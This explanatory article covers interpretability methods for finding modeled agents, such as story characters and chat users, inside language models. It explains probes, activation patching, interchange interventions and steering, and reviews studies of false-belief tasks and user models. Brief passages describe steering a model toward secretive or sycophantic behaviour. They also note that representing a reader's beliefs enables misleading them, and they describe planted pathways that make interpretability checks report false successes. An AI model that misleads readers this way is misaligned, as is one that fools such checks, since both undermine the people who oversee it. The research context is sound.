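# Interpretability methods for detecting modeled agents inside world models and language models

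## What is a modeled agent, and why look for one inside a network?

Interpretability is the study of what information trained neural networks carry, where they carry it, and how it affects their output. One branch looks for modeled agents. A modeled agent is a person, character or player, other than the network itself, that the network carries internal information about.

The simplest case is a language model, a network that predicts text, in the middle of a story. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back for it, and the text stops at "She looks in the". Sally doesn't know the marble was moved, so an author who keeps track of what she believes will write "basket". A network that predicts such authors' writing well has to favor "basket" too.

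A false-belief task is a story test in which the correct answer depends on a character's outdated belief, not on the facts. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published the Sally-Anne version in 1985, building on work by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. They used it to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and use these to predict what they will do. Anyone who tracks only the marble in the story gets the answer wrong, and most children under four name the box where the marble is now. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) break the task into steps: a character forms a belief, loses sight of the scene, and the world changes in her absence.

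Current language models pass this test. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports perfect scores for Claude, Anthropic's model, on the standard version and on a harder one about what one character thinks another believes. But this is the most famous test of its kind, and the training data may contain so many copies of the story that a model can complete it without working out what Sally believes. Sahin and colleagues raise the same concern and add that small changes to the story can cause failures. On one set of stories that researchers had selected for difficulty, GPT-4o got 9% right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. These failures are weak evidence too, because the models are now old and human adults also sometimes make mistakes on altered versions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) lists shortcuts that a test has to rule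 out, including copying, favoring whatever the text mentioned last, and matching the standard template of the task. A network could correctly answer "basket" whether or not it represents Sally's belief, so researchers have to look inside the network to find out which is the case.

### Why prediction rewards modeling people

Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At each position in a text, the network outputs a probability for every token that could come next, $p(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$. Training adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. If the story continues with "basket", the penalty is about 3.0 at a predicted probability of 5% and about 0.1 at 90%. Nobody programs the network to represent Sally's beliefs, but any internal record of what she has and hasn't seen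 will lower the penalty, even in new stories, where memorized ones help less.

Writing most fiction requires keeping track of more than where a marble is. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the start of a story to a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained only to predict the next token. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, and doesn't know that he has been quietly pursuing it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. Marks and colleagues argue that producing this continuation requires modeling what each character believes, intends and wants, and also modeling the story's implicit author.

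*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) made the general argument a few years earlier. In its account, a person with beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ forms an intention $I$ to communicate something, and this intention produces an utterance $U$. The training data contain only the utterances, but the opening of a document is evidence about $B$, $D$ and $I$, which constrain the rest of the document. For example, hardly anyone believes that rutabagas are sentient, but continuing a text that sets out the best evidence for this plausibly requires some understanding of what else a person who believed it would believe.

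Andreas argues from this that language models, while predicting text, sometimes infer "approximate, partial representations" of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the author and of other people in the text, and that these representations help cause what the network writes.

To demonstrate both claims on a small scale, Andreas invented an encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, another third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten propositions by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small LSTM on 10,000 of these articles. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running list of numbers as its memory. A linear classifier identified the author's type from that list at the fifth token 98% of the time.

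That is about as high as the score could go. Suppose A and B are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one proposition. An author who believes everything will then write five propositions from the same side one time in 16, and nothing in the text so far will distinguish that author from one who believes only that side. This limits accuracy to 47 in 48, or just under 98%, so the network had extracted nearly all the available evidence. It also used this evidence when generating text. When Andreas set the network's starting memory to the average from A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time.

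A toy experiment like this shows that next-token training can produce a model of an author. For real text, Andreas cites experiments by others. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews and found a single unit that predicted whether a reviewer was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. Forcing that unit to an extreme value determined the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. In 2021, Li and colleagues edited a network's internal representation of a beaker so that it represented the beaker as empty. After the edit, the network never produced an instruction to pour that beaker out.

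Andreas treats the beaker experiment as a case of belief, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody in the text is wrong about the beaker. What the experimenter believes matches the facts of the story, so the experiment can't show that the network attributes the information to anybody. The false-belief task is useful because Sally's belief differs from the facts of her story. Andreas describes the findings in the whole collection as narrow and task-specific, with no general-purpose representation of beliefs or desires among them.

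### Where a network could keep such information

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The numbers a network computes while it processes an input are its activations. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. The weights are the same for every story, so whatever the network represents about the Sally and the marble in a particular story has to be in the activations.

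At each position in the text, a transformer keeps a running vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines the probabilities for the next token. Many of the additions come from attention heads, components that move information from earlier positions to the current one. The earlier sentence in which Sally leaves the room can affect the prediction after "She looks in the" only through attention. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the main model in Sahin and colleagues' experiments, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, so there are 1,920 heads to search.

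Some networks choose actions instead of writing text. A network that plays a game may contain a world model, the part that represents the current state of its environment and how it will change. The network plans by running the world model forward, for example to predict what a chessboard will look like three moves after it moves a knight. Because the result depends on the opponent, the need to predict accurately pushes the world model toward representing the opponent's goals and habits, just as it pushes a text predictor toward representing Sally's beliefs. But a network could instead treat an opponent as one more regularity of the environment, like weather, and only an examination of the particular network can show whether it does.

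### Sally, the Assistant and the network

"Agent" has another current meaning, which can cause confusion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as things that perform actions, observe the effects and use the feedback to adapt. Products that use a language model to browse the web or write software are agents in this sense. Sally isn't, because she acts only in the story. She is a modeled agent because the network has information about her.

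The network is also not Sally or any other character. Andreas argues that we can't usefully ask what the encyclopedia network itself believes about its toy world, because its articles contradict one another. The beliefs belong to whichever author the network is modeling at the moment.

To make a chat model, developers take a network trained to predict the next token and train it further on dialogues, so that it gives users helpful replies. Marks and colleagues call the character who gives these replies the Assistant. They treat it as a character in a story that the network generates, in principle like David or Linda. They leave open whether the network also has some agency of its own.

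The Assistant seems to have a special status among a model's personas. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) examined how often a model, in its Assistant role, claimed to have written text that it had generated as another persona. The further that persona's activations lay from the Assistant's, the less often the Assistant claimed its text (a correlation of −0.88). The pattern did not hold when other personas did the judging. So it makes sense to treat the Assistant separately and reserve "modeled agent" for everybody else. When a person asks a chatbot for help with a story about Sally, there is one network, one Assistant, and at least two candidates for a modeled agent: Sally and the person typing.

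### Why anyone wants to find them

Some of the reasons for looking are practical. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study in which researchers read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B. Users may want to know what such a model has inferred about them, and to correct it or object to the model having that information at all.

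Looking for modeled agents also matters for safety. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and colleagues on internal features that are active when humans in a text are secretive or sycophantic. Adding those features to the activations made the Assistant behave the same way. This suggests that the Assistant is made partly from what the network has learned about people in general. A network that represents its reader's beliefs also already has one of the things it would need to mislead that reader.

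The moral reason to look for a modeled agent is that it might be a mind that can be harmed. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the term "mind crime" for moral harm done to minds inside a computation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys the simulated humans.

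Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment, calls one version of this the problem of sapient models. The introductory page of Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains it with an airplane. A rough model of an airplane needs its shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings, and as its predictions improve, the computation looks more and more like an airplane flying. Similarly, the best available predictor of a man called Fred might reproduce so much of how he thinks that it is itself a person. Harm to that person would count even if they were not Fred and did not share his beliefs. If Fred might be unhappy, the system may run thousands of hypotheses about unhappy Freds and delete each one when the evidence counts against it.

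Arbital also suggests that this might not happen, because an efficient predictor might use a probability distribution over what Fred could be like and never compute any one complete Fred. Yudkowsky argues that even this shortcut might contain enough person-like computation to matter, and philosophers have no agreed test for how much is enough.

A modeled agent could suffer without anyone being cruel and without any outward sign. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) describes a digital actor whose "method acting" creates an inner model of a character, which suffers while the actor feels fine. An observer who saw only the performance could not tell this from harmless pretending. Interpretability matters here because, if there is evidence either way, much of it will be in the network's activations.

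### Present, used, rich

Three questions about a modeled agent are easy to confuse: whether the network contains information about the agent, whether it uses that information, and how rich the information is. Richness includes how much of the agent's mind the network represents, how long it maintains that representation, and whether any of the representation operates as a process or all of it is stored facts.

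A yes to one of these questions doesn't imply a yes to the next. Researchers usually test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, but a probe can succeed even if the network hasn't inferred that property. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that in the study of chat users, the wording of the users' messages was enough to predict each attribute with 91 to 98% accuracy, almost as well as the probes did. A probe can therefore recover a user's age from activations that simply carry the user's words. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match, as Andreas did by resetting the encyclopedia network's memory.

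The moral worry depends on richness, and meeting the other two criteria is little evidence of it. Information about the encyclopedia's author is clearly present in Andreas's network, and the network clearly uses it. But the network only has to infer which of three types of author wrote a given article, which is less than 1.6 bits of information. The Sally-Anne task doesn't require much more. A network could pass it by representing where Sally last saw her marble and nothing else about her mind.

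## How do probes and causal interventions work, and what can each show?

The most direct way to look for Sally's belief inside a network is to try to predict it from the activations. Researchers write a few thousand stories in which they know what each character believes. They run the network on each story and save the activation vector at one position, such as the last word before the answer. Then they train a probe to predict the belief from the vector, while keeping the network's weights fixed.

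Most probes are linear. For an activation vector $h$, a linear probe computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here $W$ is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer, and $b$ has one number for each answer. Together they give every answer a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

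Real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses only two, $h_1$ and $h_2$. Suppose a probe predicts whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket or in the box. After training, its basket score is $2h_1 - 1$ and its box score is $h_2$. A story with the activation (1.5, 1.0) gets scores of 2 and 1, so the probe gives "basket" a probability of 73%. A story with the activation (0.5, 2.0) gets scores of 0 and 2, which lowers the probability of "basket" to 12%. Training finds the weights in these formulas by reducing the same kind of penalty used to train language models.

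A probe with many weights can memorize its training examples, so its score is informative only on data it has not seen. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) probed a network that had learned chess from written game records. Each activation vector had 512 numbers and each square had 13 possible states, so probing each square took 6,656 weights. Karvonen trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. For stories about beliefs, the test set also needs new names, containers and plots, because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognizing the wording.

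A probe can only output one of the labels its trainers gave it. The basket-or-box probe provides at most one bit about Sally, and its score would be the same whether the network represented her whole personality or nothing else about her. Decoders that produce ordinary language, covered in a later section, are partly an attempt to overcome this limit.

### Why a high score can mislead

A probe is trained, so it may learn the task itself from activations that only identify the words. To measure how much this happens, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using activations from ELMo, an older language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so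 a probe can get them right only by memorizing each word's label.

The linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a 1,000-unit hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Its high score on random labels shows that it could have reached much of its real-label score by memorization. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy.

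A control has to test for the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed activations from successive steps of a model's written reasoning. Early steps had the property of interest more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a step's position. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes outperformed it. For Sally, a similar control would shuffle the belief labels among stories that share the same names and containers.

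A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing, because a network with random weights still mixes its input into its activations, and the probe can recover some of that input. On Karvonen's chess network, the best probe identified the contents of a square 99.6% of the time. On a copy of the network with random weights, the best probe was right 74.7% of the time, partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. For telling strong players from weak ones, the figures were 90.5% and 69.3%. The raw score therefore overstates what training contributed, which is the difference between the trained and random scores.

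### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a probe that beats these controls may be reading something the input gives away. *How High Is 0.6?* proposes judging every probe score against two other numbers. The floor is how well a set of simple inputs, which the researchers choose in advance, already predicts the property. For text, these might be counts of words and short phrases. The ceiling is how well anything could predict the property from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

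$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

When the property is a quantity, such as how angry a character is, the usual score is $R^2$, the fraction of the variation that a predictor accounts for. If $T$ is the quantity and $O$ is the simple input, the floor is $1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]/\mathrm{Var}(T)$, which is one minus the share of the variation in $T$ that remains once $O$ is known. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of $O$.

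Suppose an anger probe scores 0.60 on two collections of stories. The first collection is full of words like "furious", so word counts alone reach 0.50, and a perfect reader would reach 0.90. The probe has recovered 0.10 of the 0.40 between those two scores, so $U$ is 0.25. The writers of the second collection never name an emotion, so word counts reach only 0.10, but the scenes are ambiguous enough that even a perfect reader would reach only 0.70. The probe has recovered 0.50 of the 0.60 between them, so $U$ is 0.83. The same raw score is weak evidence of an internal representation of anger in the first case and quite good evidence in the second.

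Good false-belief stories avoid two problems that can eliminate headroom. If every character's beliefs are true, the marble's location predicts Sally's belief perfectly. The floor then equals the ceiling, and no probe score could show that the network represents her belief separately from the location. If the stories never make clear whether Sally was watching, the text doesn't settle what she believes, so the ceiling drops toward the floor.

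In one study of a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, compared with 46% for guessing. But *How High Is 0.6?* found that a predictor that used only who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips, reached 80%. When researchers relabeled the discs as "mine" and "theirs", a linear probe reached 99%, compared with a baseline of 81%. The network did represent the flipped discs linearly, but the original labels were the wrong ones for finding that representation.

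Another way to rule out a giveaway is to test the probe on data where the giveaway doesn't help. Probes for whether a statement is true score very well on comparisons of numbers, but a classifier that uses only the wording also reaches 97 to 99% there. When both were trained on those comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the wording-based classifier performed at chance, while the probes still reached 97%.

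$U$ depends on estimates of the floor and the ceiling, and setting either too low makes a probe look better than it is. If the researchers in the first anger example had set the ceiling at 0.70 instead of 0.90, $U$ would have doubled to 0.50. Word counts are a crude baseline, and a better method that still used only the surface of the text would raise the floor. Beating word counts by a comfortable margin therefore doesn't prove that the network has inferred anything about a character's mind.

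### Information that nobody uses

Even if a probe passes all of these checks, the network may not use the information the probe reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked at trials where a model had given the wrong answer, and trained a probe on the model's last-layer activations. In one setting, the probe recovered the right answer 74% of the time, about 37 times the rate of guessing, so the activations contained information that the model's output didn't reflect.

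*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzed a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It split the model's activations into many features and removed some of them. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

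Removal experiments need care too, because deleting almost anything from an activation can hurt performance. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared three methods for erasing a property from activations. With the oldest method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two cases out of three, so the damage was weak evidence about the property itself. The two newer methods did better than random removal in every case.

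### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from a model's run on one story into its run on a matched story. In the first story, Anne moves the marble from the basket to the box while Sally is outside, so "Sally will look in the" should end with "basket". In the second, Sally watches Anne move it, so the correct word is "box". The rest of the text is the same, and both stories have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. Researchers call the first prompt "clean" and the second "corrupted", although the second contains no errors.

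Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the network on the clean story and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted story and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted story again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with the saved one.

If the answer in the third run moves from "box" toward "basket", the activation carries something that matters to the difference between the stories. The usual measure uses logits, which are the scores the network gives to tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. The logit difference, $LD$, is the logit of "basket" minus the logit of "box", and the patching score is

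$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If the logit difference is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run, the score is 3.5/7, or 0.5. To search a whole network, researchers repeat the patched run for every component. Sahin and colleagues did this for every attention head in their main model, using 129 to 198 prompt pairs per condition, and scored each head by the raw change in logit difference.

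A patch can raise this score just by damaging the network. If the damaged network no longer prefers either word, the logit difference is 0, which gives a score of 3/7, or 0.43, with the numbers above. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend checking the two answers separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because the same 2-logit increase can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

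Copying an activation from the clean story into the corrupted one tests whether it is enough to restore an answer, while copying the other way tests whether the network needs it to keep the answer. These tests can give opposite results. Suppose a network answers "basket" only when two heads both signal that Sally missed the move. Restoring one head in the corrupted story doesn't bring back the answer, because the other still carries the signal from the story in which she watched. But corrupting either head in the clean story changes the answer. If one signal were enough, restoring either head would bring back the answer, and corrupting either one would have no effect because the other would still supply the signal.

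Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which normally do little on a task but take over when researchers disable the heads that usually perform it. In one study they cite, the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experimenter saw only about 30% of it. Little or no effect from disabling a component is therefore poor evidence that the component is irrelevant.

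The choice of the second prompt also affects the results. Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors for its key words, and others swap those words for similar ones. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and noise produced peaks two to five times as high in the layers that an earlier study had singled out. In a smaller GPT-2, noise even made one helpful head look harmful. They recommend swapping words, as matched belief stories do by design, because this keeps the network on the kind of input it normally handles.

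Patching can only detect differences between the two prompts. Both stories contain Sally, so whatever the network represents about her in both, such as her being a child or a person at all, is the same before and after the patch. This limits what patching can show about the richness of a modeled character, because even a flawless experiment on false beliefs may reveal nothing else about her.

### Interchange interventions

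A patch that changes the answer doesn't show what the activation contained. Replacing the entire residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, with the vector from a run that answered "basket" will always produce "basket", because that vector determines the output. The vector might carry Sally's belief or just the word "basket".

Researchers can separate these possibilities by writing down an algorithm that the network might be running and checking whether swapping activations between runs has the effects that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds $x$ and $y$, stores the sum at some location, and then adds $z$. Given 1, 2 and 3, it outputs 6. Researchers then run it on 4, 5 and 6, take the activation from the suspected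 location, and put it into the first run. If the location holds $x + y$, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Neither original problem has that answer, so copying a finished answer can't explain the result.

The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. This is a harder test than getting the right answers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four inputs to a small logic problem but scores 81.25%, because six of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong output.

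In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied the method to stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks. They hypothesized that Llama-3-70B-Instruct first identifies the correct drink by its position in the story, first or second, and only later retrieves the word. In one pair of stories, the correct answer to the first was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the correct answer to the other was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they copied activations from the middle layers of the "tea" run into the "coffee" run, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the coffee story, as the hypothesis predicts. When they copied activations from later layers, it answered "tea". The model therefore carried a pointer to the answer in its middle layers and the word itself in later ones.

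Probes are much less discriminating than interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues tested both methods on a version of BERT, a 2018 language model, that they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes found information about the relation between two phrases at nearly every location tested, and subtracting the score on a control task made no real difference. Interchange interventions identified only a few locations where the network used that information.

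The main weakness of interchange interventions is in how researchers match the steps of an algorithm to parts of an activation. A step rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so they often train a map that rearranges the activation into separate pieces, one for each step. A powerful enough map can create the match itself, which is the same problem that Hewitt and Liang found with large probes. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language task with randomly weighted networks that couldn't do the task. Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this result, but it assumes that the network stores its information linearly, and nobody knows whether this is always true.

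### Activations the network would never produce

Every intervention puts a network into a state it didn't reach by itself, and sometimes into one it never could. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose all of a network's normal activations for some class lie within a circle of radius 1 centered at (0, 0), including one at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first activation with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found shifts away from normal activations with several popular methods, including some that had changed the output exactly as intended.

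These shifts are often harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. They become a problem when an abnormal activation triggers a pathway that ordinary text never triggers, and that pathway happens to produce the expected answer. The experiment then appears to succeed, but it has identified a mechanism that the network doesn't use on ordinary text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, deliberately created this problem by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways were designed to stay inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". They used a popular method that learns by trial which direction in the activations to swap. For the three types of pathway that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81 to 100% of the method's successes on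 this task came mostly through the planted pathways when it learned on the altered models. Measuring how far the patched activation was from normal ones didn't reliably expose the false successes.

Results in unaltered models are more reassuring. Among successful interventions of the standard kinds, at most 0.8% relied on neurons working outside their normal range. But Liu and Chen's check detected no more than 2.6% of the false successes from the fourth type of pathway, in which every neuron stays within its range and only the combination is abnormal. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and none of the tasks involved beliefs. For now, false successes seem rare in simple patching experiments and a more serious risk when researchers use an optimizer to find the intervention.

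### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the network runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the original activation, $v$ is a direction associated with some property, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers usually take $v$ from a probe's weights or compute it by subtracting the average activation on examples without the property from the average on examples with it.

In the two-number example, the direction from "box" toward "basket" is (2, −1), the difference between the probe's two rows of weights. Adding it once to the activation (0.5, 2.0) gives (2.5, 1.0), and the probe's probability for "basket" rises from 12% to 95%. This probability necessarily rises because the direction comes from the probe's own weights, so the increase is not evidence about the network. The test is whether the network now completes the story with "basket". Even then, the direction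 could have made that word more likely without changing the belief that the network attributes to Sally. If steering has changed that belief, other answers should change too, such as whether she will be surprised to find the basket empty.

Karvonen used steering to delete a piece from the chess network's internal board without changing the written record of the game. The edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal with the piece gone from 40.5% to 92.0%. This is strong evidence that the network chooses moves using the board that the probe reads. In one example, the edit removed a pawn from the probe's picture of the board as intended, but it also made the other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen steered for playing strength, too large a push led to illegal moves and random characters.

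Any large change to the activations can disturb the output, so steering needs a comparison with random directions of the same length. Sahin and colleagues subtract the effect of a random direction from every result. On belief stories, steering with directions taken from other belief stories moved the logit difference toward the alternative answer by 20.9 more than random directions did. When they shuffled the same directions among the attention heads, the effect was within 1 logit of zero. The size of the change therefore couldn't explain the result, which depended on which direction was applied to which head.

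A successful steering experiment shows that an intervention can control an output, but it doesn't explain how the network normally produces that output. It may also not show which modeled agent's property has changed. For example, adding a direction for sadness at every position may make a whole story gloomier without changing which character the network represents as sad.

| Method | What a good result supports | What it doesn't support |
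|---|---|---|
| Linear probe that beats its control task, a random network and the text floor | The activations contain information about the property in a form that is easy to read | The network uses the information, or represents anything else about the agent |
| Removing a property, with random removal as a control | The output depends on what the researchers removed | The network uses it in the way they suppose |
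| Patching from clean to corrupted | The activation is enough to restore the answer for these prompts | The activation carries a belief and not just the answer word |
| Patching from corrupted to clean | The network needs the activation to keep its answer | A component with no effect is irrelevant, since a backup may have replaced it |
| Interchange intervention with a linear map | The activation plays the part of one step in a stated algorithm, on the inputs tested | No other algorithm would fit as well |
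| Steering that beats random directions | Adding the direction is enough to change the output | The network relies on that direction when nobody adds it |

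## Do chat models represent the person they are talking to?

Chat models adapt their answers to the people they talk to. A model might do this by representing the person, or just by responding to the words in the chat. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked in Llama-2-Chat-13B for a user model, which is a chat model's internal information about the person it is talking to.

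The researchers needed conversations with users whose traits they knew, and had no suitable real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations between an assistant and an invented user. For example, they instructed the models to make the user male and have the conversation reflect his gender. The labels covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with two to four categories each. The researchers tried to include non-binary users, but gave up because the generated text and the probes trained on it failed to separate gender identity from sexual orientation.

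Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe. For the reading probes, they added the start of a reply, "I think the gender of this user is", and used the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's message. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the added text prompts the model to work out the user's gender, so these probes can't show that the model would have done this unprompted. The control probes come closer to testing that.

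Asking the model directly worked badly. It declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations. In one example, the intermediate layers favored the right answer, but the last two layers overrode it.

### Steering the user model

To test whether the model used this information, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions for each trait whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, steering it toward opposite values of the trait, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to the kind of user it was meant for. When they steered with the control probes' directions, GPT-4 was right 93 to 100% of the time, depending on the trait.

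Some of the changes were unwelcome. When asked how to get from Los Angeles to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it answered that there were no direct flights.

The team then built TalkTuner, a dashboard that displays the four traits beside the chat, with a confidence level for each, and lets users correct them. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. But all 19 had college degrees and 11 were women, so a dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have done better, at 86%, if the two participants over 35 were under 65.

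Participants' observations about the answers are more informative. The dashboard wrongly showed one man as female, but this matched how the model was treating him, since it suggested dresses. When the same man asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, the model cut the trip to eight days after he lowered the dashboard's setting for his socioeconomic status. A woman who changed her gender setting to male thought the answers improved. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing the chatbot's inferences about them, but participants overall strongly wanted the display.

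### What the wording gives away

The main challenge to the probe results comes from *How High Is 0.6?*, which found that a classifier using only the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in these conversations predicts the traits almost as well as the probes. The table compares the accuracy of the two methods and shows how often steering succeeded.

| Trait | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Steering with reading probe | Steering with control probe |
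|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The wording even predicts every trait slightly better than the control probes do, so a probe has almost no room to improve on it and thereby show that the model had inferred anything. Chen and colleagues pointed out that their probes became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But later layers might only make the same verbal cues easier for a linear probe to read.

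When *How High Is 0.6?* trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama's, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 76 and 90%, which suggests that part of the cue was GPT-3.5's style rather than anything about the user. The effect of style may be small, though. For gender, a classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations reached only 77%, one point more than the one trained on GPT-3.5's, so most of the drop came from Llama's invented users revealing their gender less clearly. The corresponding gaps were five points for age and seven for socioeconomic status.

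Conversations written to display a trait can't settle whether Llama-2-Chat has a user model. Chen and colleagues also tested their gender probes on comments by 3,044 real Reddit users, five comments each. The reading probe was 85% accurate and the control probe 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is better evidence, because the probes weren't trained on such text and nobody had told the commenters to sound male or female. But without a wording-only score for the same comments, it isn't clear how much of the 85% reflects inference by the model.

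The steering result doesn't have this problem. The question stays the same while the activations change, so its wording can't explain why the answers differ. General damage to the model can't explain it either, because GPT-4 would then have been guessing and got about half the pairs right. The control probes were worse than the wording classifier at predicting every trait, but their directions steered the model better than the reading probes' did. So a probe can find a direction that affects what the model writes even when it fails to show that the model has inferred something.

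Steering doesn't show what the direction represents. It may have made the model treat the user as a woman, or it may just have made feminine vocabulary more likely. Questions about hairstyles can't distinguish these possibilities, because the answer would be the same either way. The shortened Maldives trip is harder to explain by vocabulary, but it's a single anecdote.

### Stereotypes against stated facts

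In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out that Chen and colleagues' invented users mostly revealed their traits through stereotypes, so researchers can't use the data to separate what a user states from what a model assumes. To avoid this problem, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each opened with an introduction that either stated a trait ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or gave no personal information. Over the next six rounds, the user asked about foods, drinks, hobbies or personality traits. Some conversations used neutral items, such as bread, and others used items that people associate with a particular group, such as miso soup.

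Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on the introductions and applied them to later parts of the conversations. This avoids much of the wording problem. A word-based classifier trained on the introductions would learn phrases that state a race, but that training would give it no basis for linking miso soup to one.

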